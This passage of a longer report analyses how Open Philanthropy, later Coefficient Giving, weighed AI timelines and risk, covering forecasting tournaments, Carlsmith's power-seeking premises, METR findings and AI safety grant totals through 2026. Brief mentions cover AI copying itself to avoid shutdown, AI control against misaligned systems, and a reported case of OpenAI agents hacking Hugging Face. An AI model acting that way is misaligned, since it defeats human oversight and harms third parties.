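Berger's test is reasonable, and Sempere's objection can pass it, because a missed Pareto improvement is a practical loss. The size of the loss depends on how far the implied rate moves. If $1 million bought 10 units of either good in year one, and 10 of A or 11 of B in year two, the swap would gain only one unit of B. A foundation could sensibly forgo that gain to keep its budgets stable. When the rate changes tenfold, as in the earlier example, keeping budgets stable means forgoing a much larger gain.

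Some evidence suggests that real rates change a good deal. In 2023, Oehlsen estimated that the next opportunity in farm animal welfare was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in an earlier analysis of campaigns in that field, because many of the best opportunities had already been funded. Unless opportunities to help people had become less cost-effective at a similar pace, the implied rate between hens and people had changed, and spending more on hens early and less later might have left both causes better off. But the estimate compares a marginal grant with an average one, and the funder might not have foreseen the decline.

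Oehlsen also wrote that Open Philanthropy's methods allowed direct comparisons between animal and human work, but that it had not stress-tested their consistency for that purpose. Sempere admitted knowing little about the organization's internal workings. Neither estimated how much good Open Philanthropy had forgone by keeping separate budgets.

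## Applying the methods to disagreements about AI timelines and risk

People disagree about timelines, meaning how soon AI will reach a given level of ability, and about how likely it would then be to cause a catastrophe. Some timeline forecasts can now be checked, and the people who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate. Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, so a funder has to decide how much accuracy about timelines counts as evidence of good judgment about risk.

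### Forecasts that have come due

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about dangers that included AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Longterm Wiki gives the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100 as 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

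The tournament also included short-run questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four milestones that AI later reached.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
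| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, but it came only in AI. Some of the experts' success on AI may therefore reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field.

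Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, which supports consulting many views. But even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views about long-run risks. This is a weak test because each participant's score combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so someone who understood AI unusually well could still have an average score. More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human ability in every area. Superforecasters gave this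 a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Two groups that could not persuade each other

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its smaller study, which paired people worried about AI with sceptics. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that eleven people on each side spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

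By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen only from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer to one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. For both groups, another informative sign was whether their own peers would change their minds.

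The two groups seemed to disagree about more than AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. This resembles the difference between sequence thinking and cluster thinking, but the number of steps in an argument depends on how someone writes it down. A reader of the full study pointed out that the concerned group's summary of its own position began with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". On that view, survival requires the long chain, so distrusting long chains doesn't help a funder decide between the two positions. If catastrophe requires six things that are each 80% likely, its probability is 26%, but if survival requires six such things,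 the probability of catastrophe is 74%.

### What the pace of progress leaves open

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If all the risk comes from such AI, dividing each group's risk estimate by these figures roughly shows how dangerous the group thought it would be: about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The gap is about as wide as before.

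They did disagree about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group expected this in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A score on a mathematics test is only indirect evidence about any of these. The groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years when it included outcomes such as a collapse in human wellbeing, with median estimates of 30% and 40%.

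A newer survey gives some idea of how much the pace of AI progress alone affects forecasts of risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid, a fivefold difference. The forecasts of the concerned and sceptical groups of 2023 differed by a factor of more than 160. Those groups were forecasting a somewhat different event, but if a factor of five is about right, their forecasts could still differ by a factor of more than 30 even if they agreed completely on the pace of progress by 2030.

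AI models have also begun to make such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in September four leading models' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median was 6%, compared with 2% for human experts. One reason to include the models as a perspective is that in July a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test. However, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. The models also have no track record of forecasting catastrophes.

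### Open Philanthropy's anchors and its chain of premises

Open Philanthropy handled timelines and risk in separate reports. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 methods, then allowed for better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets.

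The first step was the most uncertain, so she used six "anchors" and gave each a weight. She gave a combined 65% to three that involved training a neural network about as powerful as a human brain on short, medium or long tasks. She gave 5% to the amount of computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, 10% to the amount done over the whole of evolution, and 10% to an anchor based on the size of the human genome. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low. The median date was around 2050.

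Getting from each anchor to a date takes sequence thinking, because the date depends on a chain of best guesses about prices and spending. Weighting the anchors looks more like cluster thinking, but Cotra treated them as rival hypotheses and combined them into one probability distribution, with no extra limit on the less reliable ones. An extreme anchor could not dominate the result even without such a limit, because probabilities are bounded, whereas estimates of how much good an action does are not. The evolution anchor, for example, requires far more computation than the others, but with a weight of 10% it can move only a tenth of the probability to later dates.

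Karnofsky came closer to cluster thinking in 2021, when he considered Cotra's report alongside surveys of AI researchers and an estimate by his colleague Tom Davidson. Davidson's estimate, based on how long ambitious research goals usually take, was about 8% by 2036. Karnofsky himself estimated more than 10% by 2036 and roughly 50% by 2060.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke one route to catastrophe by 2070 into a chain of six premises, estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones held, and multiplied the probabilities.

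| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
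| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Small disagreements about each premise compound. Raising each of the first five credences by ten percentage points would increase the result to 12%, and lowering each by ten points would reduce it to 1.8%. Carlsmith called his 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. He warned that the premises were imprecise and that people find it hard to imagine how they would see a later premise if the earlier ones had come true. His figure also excludes other ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

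Carlsmith's premises were useful even to people who distrusted the probability he calculated from them, because they could say which premise they rejected. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches the premises to narrower claims that researchers can look for evidence on, such as the claim that AI systems know when they are in training and when people are using them. Karnofsky recommended using sequence thinking in this way.

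Open Philanthropy then asked outside reviewers to go through the same premises. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrived at over 75%. Consulting reviewers with such different outlooks is a step towards cluster thinking, but a funder still has to decide how to weigh their answers. An average of those two figures would be nearly 38%, almost all of it due to Soares's estimate.

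In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest with $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views. Entrants could address the chance of AGI by 2043, or the chance that humanity would catastrophically lose control of AGI if it arrived by 2070. Most of the winners argued for later dates or lower risks. One of the two first prizes went to an argument from financial markets. If investors expected AI to soon make everyone rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would be higher than they were. Karnofsky had this kind of outside view in mind when he advised amateurs to trust the market price. A third-prize essay reworked Carlsmith's chain using a range of estimates for each premise. It concluded that the average risk came mostly from a minority of very dangerous possible worlds, and that the risk was low in most of the others.

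Paying critics makes it less likely that cluster thinkers will consider only the perspectives they already had in mind. But Open Philanthropy set the questions, and the judges relied on their own sense of what was persuasive, so the contest tested Open Philanthropy's arguments better than it tested its judgement.

### How the timelines compare with METR's findings

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in November that the time horizon on largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the paper public models reached up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

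Forecasters had expected much slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast a stricter version of this measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the stricter measure also doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours by about October 2026.

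Progress in mathematics was a larger surprise. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set worth $1 million each, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them. Todd had expected faster progress than most people but still gave this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

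These results make Cotra's original median of around 2050 look late, though in 2022 she had already moved it to about 2040. The results do not show that AI has become transformative in her sense. AI did less well when METR tested it on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

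Earlier in November, METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding: progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also states that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

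In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), Davidson treated the assessment as evidence on two separate questions. He moved strongly towards expecting AI to automate AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting this to set off runaway progress. A shortage of computing power for experiments, for example, could still slow progress. It takes a separate argument to show that fast progress would lead to even faster progress, and several more to show that this would lead to catastrophe.

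### How much a good record should count

In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, Alexander Berger wrote that he was struck by how much more accurate the predictions of people with short AGI timelines had been than his own. He had spent most of his career at Open Philanthropy on global health and wellbeing, and at first he doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he accepted that progress might not slow down but half expected that it would. He now saw continued fast progress as the default, though he added that extrapolating from recent gains is also how bubbles form. He described the funder's approach to AI as diversified, supporting work that seems good across many different futures, and said its leaders were paying more attention to short timelines.

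The four AI results from the 2022 tournament roughly indicate how strong such evidence is. Experts gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1. The outcomes were far from independent, since all four depended on the same general progress in AI. The right ratio for the four together is therefore probably much closer to 2.5 to 1 than to the roughly 65 to 1 that comes from multiplying their separate ratios.

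In the earlier example of the donor with two advisers, suppose the alarmed adviser had forecast like the experts and the sceptic like the superforecasters. The donor could treat the record as support for the alarmed adviser's whole worldview. Trust that began equal would then shift to 72% for the alarmed adviser and 28% for the sceptic, and a donor who divides $100 million by credence would raise AI safety's budget from $50 million to $72 million. If the ratio were 65 to 1 in the alarmed adviser's favour, the budget would rise to $98 million.

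Alternatively, the donor could count the record only as evidence about pace. If the sceptic had assumed slow progress and now accepts that it is rapid, the factor of five from the expert panel would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The average of the two advisers' estimates would barely change, from 10.05% to 10.25%, but the geometric mean would rise from 1.4% to 3.2%, passing the 2.5% threshold above which AI safety beats the health programme. A donor who had chosen health because the geometric mean was low would have to switch to AI safety, even though nobody had learned anything about whether AI systems will seek power.

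Counting a worldview's forecasting record only towards its claims about the pace of AI progress seems closer to what the evidence supports. A correct forecast supports only the beliefs that produced it, not the rest of the worldview. Forecasts of AI progress now get some of the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition requires, but forecasts of extinction get none.

The concerned arguably deserve somewhat more credit than that. If they got the pace right because they trusted trends and theoretical arguments when others found the conclusions strange, their method deserves more trust, including on risk. But the institute lists as an open question whether people who trust such arguments forecast better. It is also easy to pick out the accurate forecasters in hindsight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that researchers have long tended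 to place AGI 15 to 25 years away. Some people with short timelines in earlier decades were therefore wrong. Even recently, according to Todd, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

Which group expects faster progress can also change. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the panel expected the eight-hour milestone in 2028 and AGI in 2047, while the experts expected them in 2030 and 2050. Over nine months, the superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society about twice as much as the experts had. A funder who had permanently given experts more weight because of the 2022 results would now be favouring the slower forecasts.

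The main lesson for a cluster thinker is to give less weight, when forecasting AI capabilities, to the outside view that dramatic predictions usually come true late, if at all. That view was reasonable to include in 2020, and still is for carbon capture, but it has been a poor guide to AI capabilities. A cluster thinker should also give it less weight on the question of extinction, but with a smaller reduction, because the prediction of extinction has not been tested.

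### Whether a partial win is worth having

People who work on AI policy have explicitly argued over cluster thinking. One of them left an effective altruism conference with the impression that many attendees considered a policy or technical success worthless unless a second, harder success followed. This person replied that the second success may well never come but the first could still matter a great deal, and described the disagreement as one between sequence thinking and cluster thinking.

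Suppose a law requiring outside tests of AI systems would remove half the risk if countries also signed a treaty, and the treaty is 10% likely. If the law does nothing without the treaty, it removes 5% of the risk in expectation. But even without a treaty, an inspector might sometimes catch a dangerous system in time. If this would remove 3% of the risk, the law removes 7.7% in expectation, and more than a third of that reduction comes from cases where no treaty is signed.

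A critic objected that a sequence thinker can do this calculation by adding the inspector to the model. The reply was that sequence thinkers tend to build models with too few causal links, and so conclude too quickly that one step is necessary and another useless. The critic doubted this and suspected that it rested on impressions, since nobody had shown that sequence thinkers make this mistake more often.

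The critic is right that either kind of thinking can include the inspector. The example also has no extreme estimate to limit. Still, someone who asks several people how a law might help is more likely to hear about the inspector than someone who refines a single chain of reasoning.

The two sides may also have different chains of conditions in mind. If a catastrophe requires all of Carlsmith's premises to be true, making any one of them false prevents it by that route, and making one less likely reduces the risk in proportion, so partial wins look valuable. But if survival requires six separate successes, each 80% likely, guaranteeing one raises the chance of survival only from 26% to 33%, and achieves nothing if any of the other five is impossible. People who picture the problem in the second way will see little point in a partial win, whichever style of thinking they use.

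## Effects on AI safety funding

In 2016 Karnofsky estimated that tens of millions of dollars a year would probably fund the best work on AI risk over the next decade or so, and he expected strongly diminishing returns beyond that amount. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was on course to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year. Worldview diversification helps explain why a funder of malaria nets also had an AI programme, but it explains much less about the programme's size, which also depended on how many grantmakers the funder had hired, how many groups it could find to support and how fast the couple behind its funding wanted to give.

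### Grants from 2015 to 2026

AI safety was a tiny field when Open Philanthropy began funding it in 2015. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gathers some early estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. For 2019, 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate about $40 million for the effective altruism movement as a whole. Neither figure shows what share of Open Philanthropy's own giving went to AI.

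Some early grants were very small. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students connected to a Stanford research group ran as a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme became MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger recounts this in Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter and discloses that his wife works at MATS.

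According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder's grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Its grants in a broader category, which also includes security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organizations into the field), rose from $168 million to $351 million. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million in this broader category, slightly more than in all of 2025.

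Total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, so it must have been around $670 million in 2024. These totals give a rough idea of AI's share.

| Year | All giving | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $670 million | $168 million | About 25% |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | Up to 35% |
| 2026 (expected) | Over $2.15 billion | Over $1 billion | Probably between a third and a half |

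The shares may be a little low, since it isn't clear whether the category includes all of the funder's work on AI policy.

### How much the funder is giving in 2026

The total for 2026 is less certain because the reported figures conflict. In early September, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), a Semafor interview with Berger, reported that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion. But Berger said in the interview that it had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025, which would put it above $2 billion with four months left in the year.

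The funder's announcements also add up to more than $2.15 billion. It expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, had set aside $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity. That sum leaves out farm animals, housing, scientific research and the rest of its health work, so Smith's figure is probably too low, at least for commitments. Berger gave a rough upper limit when he said that the funder would not reach half the size of the Gates Foundation this year. It was about a tenth of the foundation's size in 2025, so half would be around $5 billion. If this year's total is $2.5 billion, AI safety will have received about 40%.

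Commitments can also take years to become spending. Resolution, a new research organization, has a $160 million grant, but $52 million of it depends on the organization's hiring and need for computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. A grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research covers two years, and $68 million for Epoch AI covers three.

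The health money may also take longer than a year to spend. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and predicts that grants will approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. The 2026 total includes money from other donors, so GiveWell will have some of Coefficient Giving's allocation left at the end of the year unless its grants go well past $1 billion.

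That allocation had been $175 million until July. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase as a one-off surge, but later in the year the funder and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028. In August the funder made its largest grant ever, contributing $212 million of a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for bednets, with GiveWell paying the rest (Coefficient Giving, 2026). So far, the funder has not taken money from its health budget to expand its AI budget.

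### Several approaches to AI safety at once

Coefficient Giving also diversifies within its AI work. Berger writes that it has no "single theory of change", or single account of how its grants would make AI go well.

Coefficient Giving hedges by funding projects that would help in most futures, along with a mix of projects that would each help in different ones. Training researchers at MATS is useful whichever line of research turns out to matter, and whether powerful AI arrives in three years or thirty. By contrast, one Coefficient Giving team works only on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. The organization's other AI teams each focus on a theme and plan for a range of timelines.

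Research agendas vary widely too. Open Philanthropy published a guide to 21 research directions for its 2025 call for technical proposals, from adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, to mathematical theory. The guide suggested about a hundred example projects. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists grants for research on computational complexity theory at the University of Texas, the nonprofit SeedAI ($1.6 million), a leadership training programme ($500,000) and work to improve AI benchmarks ($37,000).

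The two largest technical grants announced in 2026, to Resolution and Redwood, are a fairly good hedge against each other. Resolution is seeking high-confidence methods of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, and plans to have AI do much of the theoretical work. Redwood is known for AI control, which covers methods for stopping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned. Control will matter less if Resolution succeeds, and more if alignment turns out to be too hard to achieve in time. Resolution would also consider it useful to find out why alignment is hard.

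However, the money has become more concentrated. The technical grants of 2025 averaged less than $800,000 each, and Resolution's grant is larger than all of them combined. Most of the funder's grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Earlier portfolios may not have been very diverse either. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that 68% of the 2024 money for AI safety went to evaluations and benchmarking, though its total for that year, about $50 million, seems to cover only technical grants.

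Many of these grants also depend on the judgement of a few people. To make decisions faster, the funder now requires only one person besides the main investigator to approve a typical grant. Its staff have also been spending more time recruiting founders for organizations they think should exist, and one team closed a call for proposals to make room for this. A search for a founder usually starts from the staff's own view of what is missing, whereas an open call brings in ideas they haven't thought of. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) describes another open call that the funder has since launched, this time for founders with their own plans.

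### What kept the AI budget small

Whether worldview diversification raised or lowered AI safety funding depends on what the funder would have done otherwise. If it had held every cause to GiveWell's standard of evidence, AI safety would probably have received nothing in 2015. If it had allocated all its money according to the worldview with the highest expected value, AI safety might have received most of it.

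The planned division of money between worldviews doesn't seem to have limited the AI budget. In 2018 Karnofsky expected more than half of the money to go to long-termist causes. AI and biosecurity together received about 30% of the money in 2024 and about 40% in 2025. Other grants, such as those to effective altruist organizations, might also count as long-termist. But unless the funder had since lowered its target, the AI staff had room to spend more.

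Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, agreed with a critic that a shortage of grantmakers had held back the organization's technical safety work for a year or two, partly because it struggled to hire technical ones. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this job.

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of the funder's AI teams, made the same complaint in a May forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026). He expected a new hire to direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

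The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He named five organizations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes millions of dollars using temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two. Muehlhauser answered that a good organization can have a funding gap because it wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving, because the extra work falls below Coefficient Giving's bar, or because the staff there haven't had time to look at the organization again. The last reason supports Muehlhauser's complaint, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's example suggests that a funder willing to investigate less could have given more money with the same staff. By June, Hazell thought that AI safety grantmakers were already investigating less thoroughly than a year earlier.

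Fundable groups were also scarce. Favaloro wrote that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, a grantmaker reports spending most of the working day trying to get better proposals, for instance by pitching ideas to promising researchers. The two shortages are connected because, as Muehlhauser notes, grantmakers with more time can find more founders.

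Worldview diversification may have contributed to the shortage of staff. Karnofsky recommended small teams for each cause to make later growth easier. This worked only partly in AI safety, where the funder had people who knew the field and could expand the programme, but too few of them when it wanted to spend several times as much.

Tuna and Moskovitz's wishes also mattered. Their foundation supplied about four-fifths of the money in 2025, and it had long wanted to give faster than its advisers recommended. Coefficient Giving says in the July announcement about GiveWell that it now defers more to this preference because it expects more money from other sources.

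The same announcement shows that worldview diversification can play only a small part even in a very large decision. The funder's main reason for spending more on health in 2026 was that it expected much more money for health in later years, when the cheapest ways to save lives may already have funding. Another reason was that AI might make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less help. The funder chose GiveWell mostly to bring GiveWell's standard for grants closer to its own. Berger also saw GiveWell's safer grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, but his co-author, Otis Reid, thought the comparison of standards already covered this.

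### A low probability of a very large outcome

When Smith asked how Coefficient Giving differed from the Gates Foundation, Berger mentioned Coefficient Giving's early interest in AI safety. He recalled the reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which justified paying attention to something that seemed weird at the time. Cluster thinking would limit the weight given to this kind of argument.

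Berger's summary leaves out that Karnofsky also took into account how experts reacted to the concern. The argument from enormous stakes was therefore only one of several considerations.

Still, a strict cluster thinker might have waited longer. A separate budget for AI let the staff follow an argument that many experts found strange, while limiting how much money depended on it. If the whole case for AI safety had been a mistake, Open Philanthropy would have wasted about a quarter of its 2024 giving. Worldview diversification thus gave the funder some of the protection of cluster thinking without requiring everyone on staff to agree that the argument was sound.

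The funder has also spent years examining the argument. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that when he joined in 2019, a colleague summarized the beliefs under investigation as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Carlsmith later led the team that did this work. He, Cotra and Davidson left in 2025, the year before the AI budget passed $1 billion. Berger was sorry to lose them but thought it a good sign that other organizations could now support such research. He also wanted more people at the funder who could turn the research into plans for grants.

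By 2026 the case for the AI budget depended less on a small probability. The head of the funder's AI and biosecurity work thought transformative AI might arrive soon, and Berger described fast progress as the default. A cluster thinker has more reason to support the AI grants of 2026 than those of 2015, though the probability of catastrophe is still as hard to test.

### Too little, too late

Favaloro was answering a critic who had written that Open Philanthropy gave "surprisingly little" to technical AI safety and perhaps had only one full-time grantmaker for it. In 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million to technical AI safety, about 7% of its total giving.

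Berger acknowledges that the technical team had a slow start in 2024. He explains in the March letter that the field had lacked useful research directions, but by early 2025 more capable models had made AI safety experiments easier to do, and the main shortages were money and people. The team responded with its large call for proposals and faster grant approvals.

This excuses some of the delay, because a funder can't do much with money if researchers don't know what to try. But in Favaloro's account, the delay had more to do with hiring, which the funder could have started earlier. Coefficient Giving now argues that a dollar today is worth more to an AI safety organization than a dollar in two years, since organizations need time to hire and plan. By that reasoning, the field would also have benefited from more money in 2022 or 2023. Muehlhauser says his team can hire only so many junior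 grantmakers before it needs more experienced managers. A larger programme a few years earlier might have trained some of those managers.

Spending faster could also have done harm. One person who replied to Muehlhauser thought the funder's early grant to OpenAI, now one of the leading AI companies, looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight. If that is right, a larger AI budget in the early years might have paid for more such mistakes.

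### Too much

Other critics think AI safety gets too much funding. According to Smith, some people in the AI industry consider fears about AI overstated, and Coefficient Giving's ties to effective altruism have helped make it a target for them.

The funder could spend its AI money on health instead. Until July 2026, its health and wellbeing staff expected a grant to save a year of healthy life for about every $50, or to do something equally valuable. At that rate, the $351 million for AI in 2025 could have bought about seven million years of healthy life. The staff have since lowered the bar to one year for every $100. The AI teams have published no comparable figure for their own grants, and people who think the risk from AI is tiny have little reason to assume those grants would meet the health bar.

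Diminishing returns are a concern even for supporters of AI safety. On the curve Karnofsky suggested in 2016, increasing funding from $168 million to $1 billion would do only about 70% more good. He was describing a much smaller field, and a larger one can absorb more money, so the real gain could be greater. But nobody has measured how much any of these grants reduced AI risk, so it is hard to know whether his estimate was wrong or the funder has passed the point he warned about.

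The speed of these grants adds to this concern. Resolution says only six weeks passed between its first conversation with the funder and confirmation of the $160 million. The funder also approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety, 12 days after first discussing it with Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman. The funder made part of Resolution's money conditional, which offers some protection, and says it still turns down many good proposals. Waiting could also be harmful if transformative AI is only a few years away, but if the funder is wrong about this, it will have hurried unnecessarily.

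Both groups of critics may be right about different years. The funder may have spent too little when the field was small and a few good organizations could have grown, and it may now be spending more than those organizations can use well.

### Donors who made their money from AI

Coefficient Giving expects much more philanthropic money to arrive, largely because of AI companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, published by KQED, that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that new philanthropic assets, mainly from listings by Anthropic and OpenAI, could reach $370 billion. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each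 year, they would spend roughly $40 billion annually, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

Only part of this would go to AI safety, but even a small part would change the field. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropic funding for AI safety totaled less than $5 billion up to mid-2026, and suggests that the field could soon receive that much every year.

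The money might also never come. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) bases its forecast of funding for health on the value of some very volatile assets, the share that owners will give away soon, and the share of those gifts that will go to health. Coefficient Giving thinks the total is about as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be very small or zero.

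Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent reported an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would personally have guessed higher. Chen suspects that existing donors, including Moskovitz, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Another respondent suggested that losing the money might matter less because AI safety grants would be less valuable if AI had stalled. Even if so, children would still need bednets. Dividing money between AI safety and health protects a funder against being wrong about either cause, but not against a crash that shrinks both budgets.

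Another worry is that AI safety groups often scrutinize the companies whose shares will fund them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Stan argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth. Berger denied that Coefficient Giving was "the Anthropic Foundation", though Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

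### Whether many donors need one division

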